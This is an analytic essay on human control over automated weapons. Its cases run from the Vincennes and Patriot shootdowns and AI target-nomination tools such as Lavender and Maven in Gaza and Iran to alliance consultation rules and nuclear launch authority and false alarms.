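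Hawley's argument fits the Vincennes less well, because its crew had trained for the Gulf, including three exercises on the rules for using force. Fogarty judged most of the air defence team experienced and qualified. But the ship had not been in combat before that day, and a crew that can read an aircraft's altitude in a quiet exercise may not think to do so under fire. Training may therefore need to include noise, a second fight at the same time and a confident colleague who is wrong. Crist recommended that the Navy study stress and build it into battle simulations.

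CSET compared how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis and concluded that organizations can use the same technology differently. Their choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into its use or reduce it. For example, Rogers's standing orders on the Vincennes allowed only him and his tactical action officer to release weapons, while the Army had come to treat automatic mode as the normal way to fight missiles with Patriot. CSET also found that efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed, but that accidents remain possible.

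The comparison counts against ARI's claim that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, because commanders can change doctrine and training afterwards. But the loss of the F/A-18 gives the claim some support. Commanders changed the procedure within days but did not change the software, and the order they now relied on to prepare a launcher could also fire it. The comparison doesn't prove that the Navy's way is safer, since the two services faced different threats and the Vincennes accident happened on an Aegis ship where people approved the shot.

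### Who should have the last word?

The Vincennes accident seems to support giving a machine the final decision, while the Tornado accident seems to support giving it to a person. A program that refused to fire at a climbing aircraft with a civil transponder code would have stopped Rogers, at least at first. But an attacker could exploit such a rule by imitating an airliner. In April 1988, Iranian F-4s threatening American ships sent no transponder code, and Crowe pointed out that an attacker might fly in a civil air corridor to confuse his target. If the program had let Rogers override its refusal, he might well have done so, because he was convinced that he faced an F-14.

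The captain had heard that the aircraft was descending, while his ship's data showed it climbing, and no system compared the two. Even a refusal to fire that he could override would have made him face the contradiction. With a warning that the spoken report and the radar disagreed, he would have known which fact to check. For a crew with good data, such a warning seems a better use of the machine than giving it the power to decide.

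The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such contradiction to notice. They could refuse to fire, but almost everything they knew supported the machine's classification of the jet as a missile. Requiring a second person in the same battery to approve the shot would have added little, because that person would have seen the same symbol. A data link to headquarters might have shown that the jet was friendly. Waiting might also have worked, but a real missile could have destroyed the radar and killed the crew.

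The F/A-18 shootdown shows that the person with final authority over firing also needs to know which action exercises that authority. The director had the authority to hold fire and apparently meant to do so. A system that gives people final authority should therefore have separate commands for preparing a weapon and for firing it.

The formal inquiries also treated failed checks inconsistently. The Department of Defense recorded that Crist censured an officer after the Vincennes shootdown and that the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. After a Patriot shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley objected that the board was judging him in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

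### What a few failures can't reveal

Two of the 11 Patriot engagements that Hawley counts hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. If the engagements were independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent, but they weren't quite independent, since commanders changed the procedure between the two accidents. The risk per flight was much lower, at about 0.005 percent, because the two losses occurred over 41,000 sorties.

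Neither figure measures how well people caught false alarms. If Patriot's software had misidentified four friendly jets as missiles and crews had stopped two of the attacks, they would have prevented half of them. If the software had misidentified 40 and crews had stopped 38, they would have prevented 95 percent. Two aircraft would have been shot down in both cases, so investigators who studied only the shootdowns couldn't tell which had happened.

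A few accounts suggest that people have stopped some attacks. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, and The Register printed an account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, who burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The day before the Vincennes accident, the crew of another American warship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 without firing, an incident the Vincennes inquiry covers in one sentence.

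Studying only mistaken shots also leaves out the harm done by holding fire. Rogers knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, and American commanders had since reminded their captains that they didn't have to wait for an attack before defending themselves. A rule based only on Iran Air 655 would make another ship more likely to be hit as the Stark was.

The inquiries should be read with some caution, because armed forces were largely investigating their own people. Crowe assigned Iran the principal responsibility for the airliner's loss, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. The tapes from the Vincennes are better evidence than the inquiries' conclusions because they recorded the buttons that many of the console operators pressed. But investigators couldn't determine what the captain, his air warfare adviser or his tactical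 action officer did at their displays. If a navy also recorded those three positions, it could count how often its crews decided not to fire and how often that decision was right.

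## What becomes of human approval when machines propose targets in large numbers?

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had minutes to judge one aircraft. Staff who plan air strikes often have longer for each target, but software can now give them hundreds of targets at once. Still, no attack goes ahead unless a person approves it. That safeguard is weak if staff have more proposals than they can check, or if they see only the software's conclusions. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told the U.S. Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

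### How software turns data into targets

A targeting decision-support system first matches satellite images, radar signals, intercepted messages and database records that concern the same place or person, a step called data fusion. It then labels or scores each place or person, for example by the likelihood that a building is a command post. It nominates the highest-scoring ones as targets, often in order of importance and with a suggested weapon. People then approve or reject the nominations.

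Many people in the U.S. military take part in this process. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places that nobody may strike, such as schools. Specialists match the targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes, and planners turn the result into orders.

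Choices made well before the approval can weaken human judgment. Someone decides which databases to connect, and a fact stored in an unconnected one may never reach the reviewer. Someone also sets the score at which the software nominates a target. Suppose a cutoff of 90 out of 100 produces 200 names, 10 of them wrong, and a cutoff of 70 produces 1,000 names, 200 of them wrong. A commander who wants more targets can get them by lowering the cutoff. This raises the share of errors from 5 to 20 percent, but each proposal may look the same to the reviewer as before.

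In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, distinguishes software that displays information from software that produces a target profile. A civilian who joins the fighting loses legal protection only while taking part, so an officer has to know what the person is doing at the time. She can work this out if the software displays the information it has gathered, but a finished profile shows her a pattern the software selected, without the circumstances that would give it meaning. Villar concludes that approving such a profile isn't a real legal judgment. This seems too strong when the reviewer has the time and access to open the images and reports behind the profile, but it is accurate when she doesn't.

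### The cost of a proper review

One person needs 5.6 hours to review 1,000 proposals at 20 seconds each, and 500 hours at 30 minutes each.

| Time per proposal | Total for 1,000 proposals | Reviewers needed to finish in one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |

A large headquarters could probably find 63 reviewers, but it couldn't train them overnight. If the software proposes more targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have less time for each target. Ten reviewers working eight hours each would have less than five minutes for each of 1,000 targets.

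The approval rate can indicate whether reviewers are really checking the proposals. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 900. A reviewer who approves 990 has stopped at most ten of the errors. The Cipher Brief therefore recommends treating near-total approval under heavy load as a warning. The rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 99 percent of proposals from software that is right 99 percent of the time. To tell careless review from accurate software, somebody has to recheck a sample of targets without a deadline.

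### Lavender in Gaza

The 20-second figure comes from reporting on Lavender, software that Israeli forces used in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, cited anonymous sources who said the army had used the software to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, put the number at up to 37,000.

According to a passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man, and said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

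Abraham also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. This figure makes sense only as the share of marked people who were not militants, or about 3,700 of 37,000. Responsible Statecraft calls it a false positive rate, which strictly means the share of non-militants wrongly marked. In a population of about two million, a 10 percent false positive rate would mean some 200,000 people wrongly marked, far more than Lavender marked in total.

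Checking a target's sex would catch few of these errors. Suppose Lavender wrongly marked 100 people out of 1,000, and 90 of those 100 were men. A reviewer who checked only sex, at about 20 seconds a name, would spend 5.6 hours on the list and stop ten wrong attacks. The other 90 would go ahead. A half-hour review of all 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 reviewers.

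The Israeli military disputes this account. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the military's reply to The Guardian, which said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack." The Washington Times (2024) reports that a spokesman also denied that the army had automatically approved attacks on any Hamas member when 15 to 20 casualties were expected. But the military doesn't deny using Lavender, and UPI (2024) reports that another spokesman defended its use to collect and analyse information about alleged targets.

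The two accounts are partly compatible, because a database of suspects becomes a target list if officers treat it as one. The denial that approval was automatic also leaves open how long human approval took. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute nearly nine months into the war, judged that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy. It also cautioned that outsiders couldn't fully verify the claims unless Israel gave them access to its systems. The database's existence and use in targeting are well established, but the figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent depend on anonymous sources, and the first applies only to the early part of the war.

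### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States has been more open about using such software, though not about the details. Less than two weeks after the US war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* also quotes him as saying that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

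The main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone video for possible targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven combined data on enemy positions, identified which friendly unit was best placed to strike, and suggested weapons and directions of attack. Commanders could select a target and the means to attack it by clicking on a screen.

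Accounts differ on how much of this work involved Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which the Pentagon has since barred in a dispute over permitted uses. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, and ranked them. Defense One argues that Claude didn't recommend targets directly but helped the other parts of Maven work together and made them easier to use. Maven could fuse data and assess damage before language models existed. Both accounts can be right, because other parts of Maven may have produced the target list.

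By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 171 hours a day, or 22 people working eight-hour shifts. The headquarters of a major air war can surely spare 22 people, so the pace of this campaign didn't rule out a proper review. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but staff had prepared many of those strikes beforehand, so they need not have reviewed them all that day.

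### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) gives a toll of at least 175. The school stood on land that once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that it was separated from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings.

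No public evidence establishes that artificial intelligence caused the strike. In March, preliminary findings pointed to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have been the reason. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described a series of smaller failures, including overreliance on AI, in a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. The site was already wrongly labeled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, its former use, when it was entered into Maven, which then recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

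According to the officials, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, staff relied on Maven for a check that nobody had promised it would make.

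Defense One argues that the strike happened because Maven allowed targets to be selected faster than people could verify the data. The order for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for finalizing targets, which probably removed a last chance to catch the mistake. But people had already had more than six years to fix it. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, and nobody corrected the label.

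The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, partly because commanders had left them out of the planning. At the campaign's average pace, one reviewer working an eight-hour shift would have had 84 seconds per target, while ten sharing the work would have had 14 minutes. The officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts, but it might have, because the school had a public website and online maps labelled it as a school.

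Almost all of this comes from anonymous officials. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported. Officials say the investigation's report has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites sources who said Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the elections. It was still unpublished in late November, according to a report in The Atlantic relayed by Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*.

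United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. They concluded that the United States hadn't done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Their report isn't binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, and the American government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility.

### Does the software improve decisions?

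Supporters of these tools argue that they give people more information and free their time for hard cases. The clearest benefit American officers have reported from Iran is faster warnings. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving Air Force officer, cites a general who credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircraft crews in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. This can save lives, but it is little evidence of AI's value in targeting, because a mistaken target nomination can kill people, whereas a false warning may only make a crew turn away unnecessarily.

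There is less evidence that the tools help people choose targets more accurately. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls Maven the clearest example of automation improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors, but it gives no measurements. The study it cites on Maven's speed dates from 2016, the year before the project began. The group also warns that image-recognition software can perform badly in unfamiliar places. A model trained on overhead images of Houston wouldn't do well in Russia or Germany, and its wrong answers could look as confident as its right ones.

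The argument that software can free up time for hard cases is sound in principle. Suppose a staff has 500 hours to review 1,000 proposed targets, of which 900 are simple and 100 are hard. If the staff spends the same time on each, each gets 30 minutes. If software lets the staff review each simple one in ten minutes, the simple ones take 150 hours in total, which leaves three and a half hours for each hard one.

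Software that prepares target lists can give people more time to check the hard cases, but only if commanders don't use the saved time to strike more targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The staff could have used those hours for checking, but their orders were to hit as much as possible at once. The software also has to identify which cases are hard. The site at Minab would probably have looked simple, because it was a fixed compound that the main database had listed as military for years.

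The same case also supports the argument about information. The analyst's 2019 remarks could have prompted a second look, and software connecting the two systems could have shown them to the reviewer. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that search the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. This is a more promising use of software than producing longer lists, because it adds a check without adding proposals for people to review. But it could encourage automation bias if staff come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound.

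### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

In Ukraine, software helps to find targets and also completes some attacks after the operator has lost contact. The Avengers software only finds targets, up to 12,000 a week, and people decide which ones to use scarce munitions on. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 6,000 hours a week, or 150 people working 40 hours each, while reviewing each for 20 seconds would take two people. A tank in the open needs much less than half an hour, and many targets are never attacked, so a sensible number of reviewers is somewhere between two and 150.

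Attack drones act alone mainly in the last part of the flight, where jamming can cut the radio link. With terminal guidance, the operator picks a target on the video, and software steers the drone into it even if the operator loses the picture. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy is still rare in Ukraine. Most drones use autonomy for this final approach, navigating through jamming or avoiding collisions, not for selecting targets. The operator therefore still decides whether to launch, where to search and what to hit.

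An operator who loses the link to a drone after it locks onto a target can no longer override the attack. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second locks onto a truck 500 metres away and then loses its link. It hits 20 seconds later. If the driver gets out and surrenders during that time, the operator can't see it and can't turn the drone away. The drone still isn't an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, because a person selected the truck.

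The Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, goes further by detecting and destroying Russian drones without a person approving each interception. Russian attack drones carry no people, so a mistaken interception is much less likely to kill someone than a mistaken strike on a vehicle, as long as no crewed aircraft are nearby.

Ukraine has strong reasons to hand more of the work to machines. One brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in one week. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, wants operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and his ultimate goal is full autonomy. Moving operators away from the front protects them, but it probably also makes them depend on longer communication links, which an enemy has more chances to cut. Losing those links gives Ukraine another reason to let drones do more by themselves.

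### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person nearest a failed automated system takes the blame, despite having had little power to control it. Blaming that person can protect the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light led operators to believe that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. Many people still blamed the operators for the accident.

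An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is in a similar position. Her name is on the decision, but other people chose the data, the cutoff score, the number of targets and the time she had for each. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand had also largely followed his Army training.

The idea is only a partial defence. An approver who could have refused or asked for more time still bears some of the blame. How much depends on what she could have known and the consequences she would have faced for refusing. Commanders who judged her by the number of targets she approved would bear more of the blame. The Cipher Brief argues that accountability has to cover the people who designed the process, not just the operator who made the last click.

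At Minab, the approver's position is harder to judge because nobody has said publicly who signed off on the strike. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, while some staff using it expected the software to find the flaws. If the Pentagon's report blames only the last officer to approve the target, it will put that officer in the moral crumple zone. To avoid this, it would also have to explain why nobody acted on the analyst's 2019 remarks, who cut the teams that might have checked the site, and who set the pace.

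## Who must be consulted before force is used, and can consultation fit into minutes?

The strike on the school at Minab went ahead without a review by the teams whose job was to prevent civilian harm. Rules on consultation are meant to give such people a say before an attack, but their influence depends on how much power the rules give them. In the weakest form, a decision-maker informs others of her plan, hears their views and then does as she thinks best. Consultation binds her when the others can stop the attack by refusing. In a joint decision, neither side can act alone. Between 1959 and 1963, for example, a British officer's key launched a Thor nuclear missile based in England, and an American officer's key armed its warhead.

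If nobody answers the telephone, a commander who only has to inform others can go ahead, but one who needs their consent has to hold fire. The more people she has to consult, the more likely it is that at least one can't be reached. If four officials must all consent to an attack, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being reachable within five minutes, she can reach all four in that time only 66 percent of the time. If she calls them one after another and each conversation takes three minutes, she needs 12 minutes, so governments that expect to have little time use conference calls.

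### Lawyers and approval levels

A military lawyer can usually advise a commander on the use of force but not veto it. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states that joined it to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary". The lawyer's objection can still influence the commander, who will find it harder to defend herself later if she overrules it.

Approval levels are stricter, requiring a more senior person's consent for a planned strike as the expected number of civilian deaths rises. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and he had approved them all. They may have taken only their strongest cases to him, so the approval rate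 alone doesn't show whether he examined them closely.

A rule of this kind depends on an estimate that staff or software produce before anyone senior hears of the target. If the limit is 30 deaths, an estimate of 29 leaves the decision in the field instead of sending it to Washington. If planners at Central Command believed the label identifying the Minab site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, they probably expected few civilian deaths there and had no reason under the rule to seek higher approval. The same bad data can therefore cause a mistaken strike and prevent the consultation that might have caught the mistake.

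Troops under attack can usually call for a strike in self-defence without going through the full review, since they might die waiting. Task Force 9, an American special operations unit in Syria, usually operated far behind the front line. Yet by late 2018 it was claiming self-defence for about 80 percent of the strikes it called in, according to an Air Force officer cited in The New York Times in 2021.

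### Allies

NATO settled its basic rule on nuclear consultation, part of the Athens guidelines, in May 1962. Members with nuclear weapons would consult their allies before using them if time and circumstances permitted. NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1962) from the Athens meeting lists procedures for the role of nuclear weapons among the ministers' business. A NATO history traces the talks to a defence policy report that Secretary General Dirk Stikker had submitted that April.

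The ministers expected very little chance to consult after an unmistakable Soviet nuclear attack, but thought there would be time after a full-scale conventional attack. They made their firmest promise for a smaller Soviet attack that conventional forces couldn't stop. In that case, the allies would consult before anyone used nuclear weapons.

The allies had more influence over planning, because they could do it in peacetime. They set up the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966. When Rogers, President Nixon's secretary of state, wrote a memorandum on its work, the group had four permanent members (the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy) and three rotating ones, so only seven of NATO's 15 members had a seat at a time. The Europeans were still drafting guidelines for using tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons, and they disagreed with the Americans about what the weapons were for.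 The battlefield would probably have been in Europe, so the Europeans had a strong reason to want a say.

South Korea has a newer version of this promise. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any possible use of nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula. The two governments set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, which first met that July, to plan together and practise communicating in a crisis. The American president still decides alone whether to use the weapons. A ballistic missile would cover the distance of about 200 kilometres from Pyongyang to Seoul in minutes, so the group's influence probably depends on what it settles before a crisis.

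Britain got a stronger promise about American bases on its territory. In 1952 Winston Churchill and President Truman agreed that using them in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". But they added the qualifier "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", which left room for dispute over whether circumstances had allowed a joint decision.

### Legislatures

The War Powers Resolution, passed in 1973 over President Nixon's veto, requires the U.S. president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending American forces into hostilities, and to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them. The House committee behind the bill said that consulting meant asking members for advice while a decision was still pending, rather than telling them about it afterwards.

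The American raid on Libya in April 1986 shows how limited consultation can be. President Reagan met congressional leaders at about four in the afternoon, Washington time. The bombers had left England more than three hours earlier, and they dropped their bombs at about seven. The leaders could still have asked him to recall the aircraft, but they had little time to gather evidence against a plan they had just heard.

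On 8 April 1986, six days before the raid on Libya, Reagan asked for Margaret Thatcher's agreement because the bombers would fly from British bases. She questioned him about the targets before she agreed. France refused to let the bombers cross its territory, so they had to fly a much longer route around Spain. These governments could bargain with Reagan or obstruct him because they controlled something he needed, whereas Congress, which had a statute requiring consultation, was mostly just briefed. The raid wasn't especially urgent, and Reagan could have spoken to congressional leaders when he wrote to Thatcher. Secrecy is a more likely reason for the delay than lack of time.

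### How the exception for urgency grows

The rules come from different decades and protect different people, but each makes some allowance for urgency.

| Rule | Who has a say | Can they stop the use of force beforehand? | Allowance for urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| American strikes in Iraq, 2003 | The defense secretary | Yes | Self-defence strikes didn't need his approval |
| Athens guidelines, 1962 | NATO allies | No | If time and circumstances permit |
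| Washington Declaration, 2023 | South Korea | No | "Every effort to consult" |
| American bases in Britain, 1952 | The British government | Yes | "The circumstances prevailing at the time" |
| War Powers Resolution, 1973 | Congress | No | "In every possible instance" |

A rule that requires consultation only when there is time covers fewer decisions as conflict gets faster, even if nobody amends it. Suppose consultation takes 30 minutes, and a commander faces 100 decisions. In a slow conflict, 80 of them might leave her at least 30 minutes, so she consults on those 80. If faster weapons reduce that number to 20, she consults on only 20. She obeys the rule in both conflicts, but the people it was meant to protect are consulted on a quarter as many decisions in the faster one.

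The person who must consult others usually also judges whether there is time to do so. She has a reason to decide there isn't, since consultation could delay her or end in a refusal. The people she didn't consult can challenge her judgment only after the attack, when they may lack the evidence to show that she could have waited.

Faster technology can also make consultation easier when the target will stay in place. If software lets planners prepare a strike in one hour instead of 24, they could spend the other 23 hours consulting lawyers, allies and legislators.

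### Agreeing in advance

When there is no time to consult during an attack, the usual substitute is to consult ministers, lawyers and allies beforehand and then delegate the authority to use force. This suited the destroyer captains in the Red Sea, because everyone could foresee what an incoming missile would look like and nearly everyone would want to stop it.

A government that consents in advance loses the chance to judge the facts of the day. Suppose an ally agrees in January that American forces may strike any launcher being fuelled near its border. In June, a launcher is being fuelled beside a hospital full of people who have fled the fighting. The January agreement may cover the strike, but the ally never considered that case and might have refused. Since January, it might also have elected a new government or learned that the enemy fuels its launchers for exercises.

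A new British prime minister decides in advance what the country's nuclear submarines should do if an attack destroys the government. The prime minister writes the decision by hand in a letter to each submarine's commander, who opens it only if that happens. The letter can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgment or to place the submarine under an ally's command. The prime minister can take days over the decision and ask anyone for advice, but has to make it without knowing who will attack, why, or whether the war will already be over when the letter is opened.

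Advance consultation is therefore most useful when the situation that arises matches the one discussed. It is less useful when many different situations are possible, which is also when a second opinion on the day would help most.

### From a missile warning to a president's order

Deciding how to respond to a nuclear attack on the United States would leave less time for consultation, relative to what is at stake, than any other decision about force. The president has sole authority to order the use of U.S. nuclear weapons. He may ask the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of U.S. Strategic Command for advice, but no law requires him to, and none of them can veto his order. An officer may refuse a clearly unlawful order but would have very little time to establish that it was unlawful.

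The following sequence for missiles from Russian silos is approximate, because the real procedures are secret and the times depend on the attack.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The missiles leave their silos |
| About 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust |
| About 2 to 5 | Warning officers judge whether the attack is real and report how confident they are |
| About 5 to 10 | A conference call links the president with commanders and advisers, who describe the attack and his options |
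| About 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the approaching warheads |
| About 20 to 25 | The president has a last chance to order missiles out of American silos before the warheads arrive |
| About 30 | The warheads arrive |

On these figures, the president has between 10 and 20 minutes if he acts on the satellite warning, and between 5 and 15 if he waits for the radars to confirm it. Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive 10 to 15 minutes after launch, so it could hit before the conference ended.

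If the president gives no order, the missiles stay in their silos. The deadline exists because warheads could destroy those silos, and the president may want to launch the missiles before he loses them. American submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. The United States could therefore plan to wait out the attack, so the shortage of time is partly a choice. Supporters of the option to launch early argue that an enemy who expected to destroy the silo missiles on the ground would be more tempted to attack, and that an attack might also kill the president or cut his communications. These arguments are serious, but they have to be weighed against the risk that he launches because of a false alarm.

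If he does give an order, officers in a command centre check his identity against a code card he carries, then send a short coded message to the crews. In an underground launch centre, two officers compare the message with codes from a safe and turn their keys together. The key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both, and normally a second launch centre must also send a launch command. The crews could fire within a few minutes of getting the message.

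This two-person rule protects well against a rogue officer. If each of two officers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to launch without authority, and those chances were independent, the chance of both trying would be one in a million. But the officers check only whether the order is authentic. They don't see the warning data and can't ask what advisers told the president, so if he gives a valid order because of a false alarm, they will carry it out. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for this work, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

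### What gave people room to doubt

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Commanders held a conference and asked for the raw data from the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. During the alarm, which lasted about six minutes, fighters took off and the president's emergency command aircraft left without him.

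A chip worth 46 cents caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. The warning computers continually sent test messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and screens showed first two missiles, then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. But the screens at different headquarters didn't match, and the sensors had detected nothing. Three days later the fault produced a second false alarm.

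Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call reporting 220 missiles, then told in a second call that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates linked this to the 1979 false alarm caused by exercise data, but that alarm came in mid-morning in Washington, so the June 1980 alarm fits his account better.

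Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. His computer reported with high confidence that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, that he knew the satellite system was new and flawed, and that colleagues watching the satellite picture couldn't see a launch. He also said he had thought the chances that the alarm was false were about even. Soviet investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

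Petrov's doubt spared his superiors from having to decide, in a tense month, how to respond to a report from their own warning centre that an attack had begun. Popular accounts often claim that he prevented a nuclear war, but he couldn't have launched anything, and his superiors would probably have looked for confirmation from radars before they acted.

In each of these cases, people had information that the fault hadn't affected. The exercise data appeared on the screens in Colorado but not in the satellite data, the bad chip sent different numbers to different headquarters, and the clouds that triggered a false alarm from a Soviet satellite couldn't produce a radar track. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such second source. Petrov also had some understanding of how his system could fail, unlike the pilots who distrusted their automation without knowing its weaknesses.

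Frequent false alarms may also have helped. A 1980 Senate inquiry counted 147 false indications in 18 months, about one every four days, that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as a possible attack. Officers therefore knew that an alarm was usually nothing, but the same experience could have made them slow to believe a real attack, just as Red Sea crews used to false echoes might dismiss a missile.

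The alarms of November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980 and September 1983 all ended without a launch, but four good outcomes are weak evidence that such alarms are safe. If the alarms were independent and equally dangerous, this record would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of disaster as high as 53 percent per alarm. The true chance was probably far lower, because none of the four got as far as a leader's decision, but the outcomes alone don't show that.

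### Nuclear authority given in advance

President Eisenhower worried that a surprise attack might kill him or cut him off from his forces. In 1957 he authorized some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him, and by the end of 1959 they had detailed instructions, which stayed secret for decades. They could act if an attack left no time to consult him or if they couldn't reach him. The arrangement made him nervous, and he wanted strict conditions because a commander who misread a confused situation could start a nuclear war.

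Authority of this kind can spread further than the person who granted it intended. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the American commander there had given similar authority to his subordinates. One reason was that the commander's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days. An ordinary radio fault could therefore have met one of the conditions for acting alone. President Johnson narrowed the instructions in 1968 so that commanders could no longer use this authority to respond to a conventional attack.

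The Soviet Union's partly automatic Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was designed to let Soviet forces retaliate after an attack had killed their leaders. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, the General Staff would switch the system on in a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shaking and radiation, and test whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and got no reply, it would pass launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

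According to Yarynich, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but the leadership rejected it. The last step needed approval from the people in the bunker, who would have known little beyond the sensor readings and been cut off from anyone they could consult. Some other former officials described a system that needed no human at the last step. Yarynich's account is more detailed, but no outsider has been able to inspect the system. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but it isn't publicly known how much of the procedure now depends on people.

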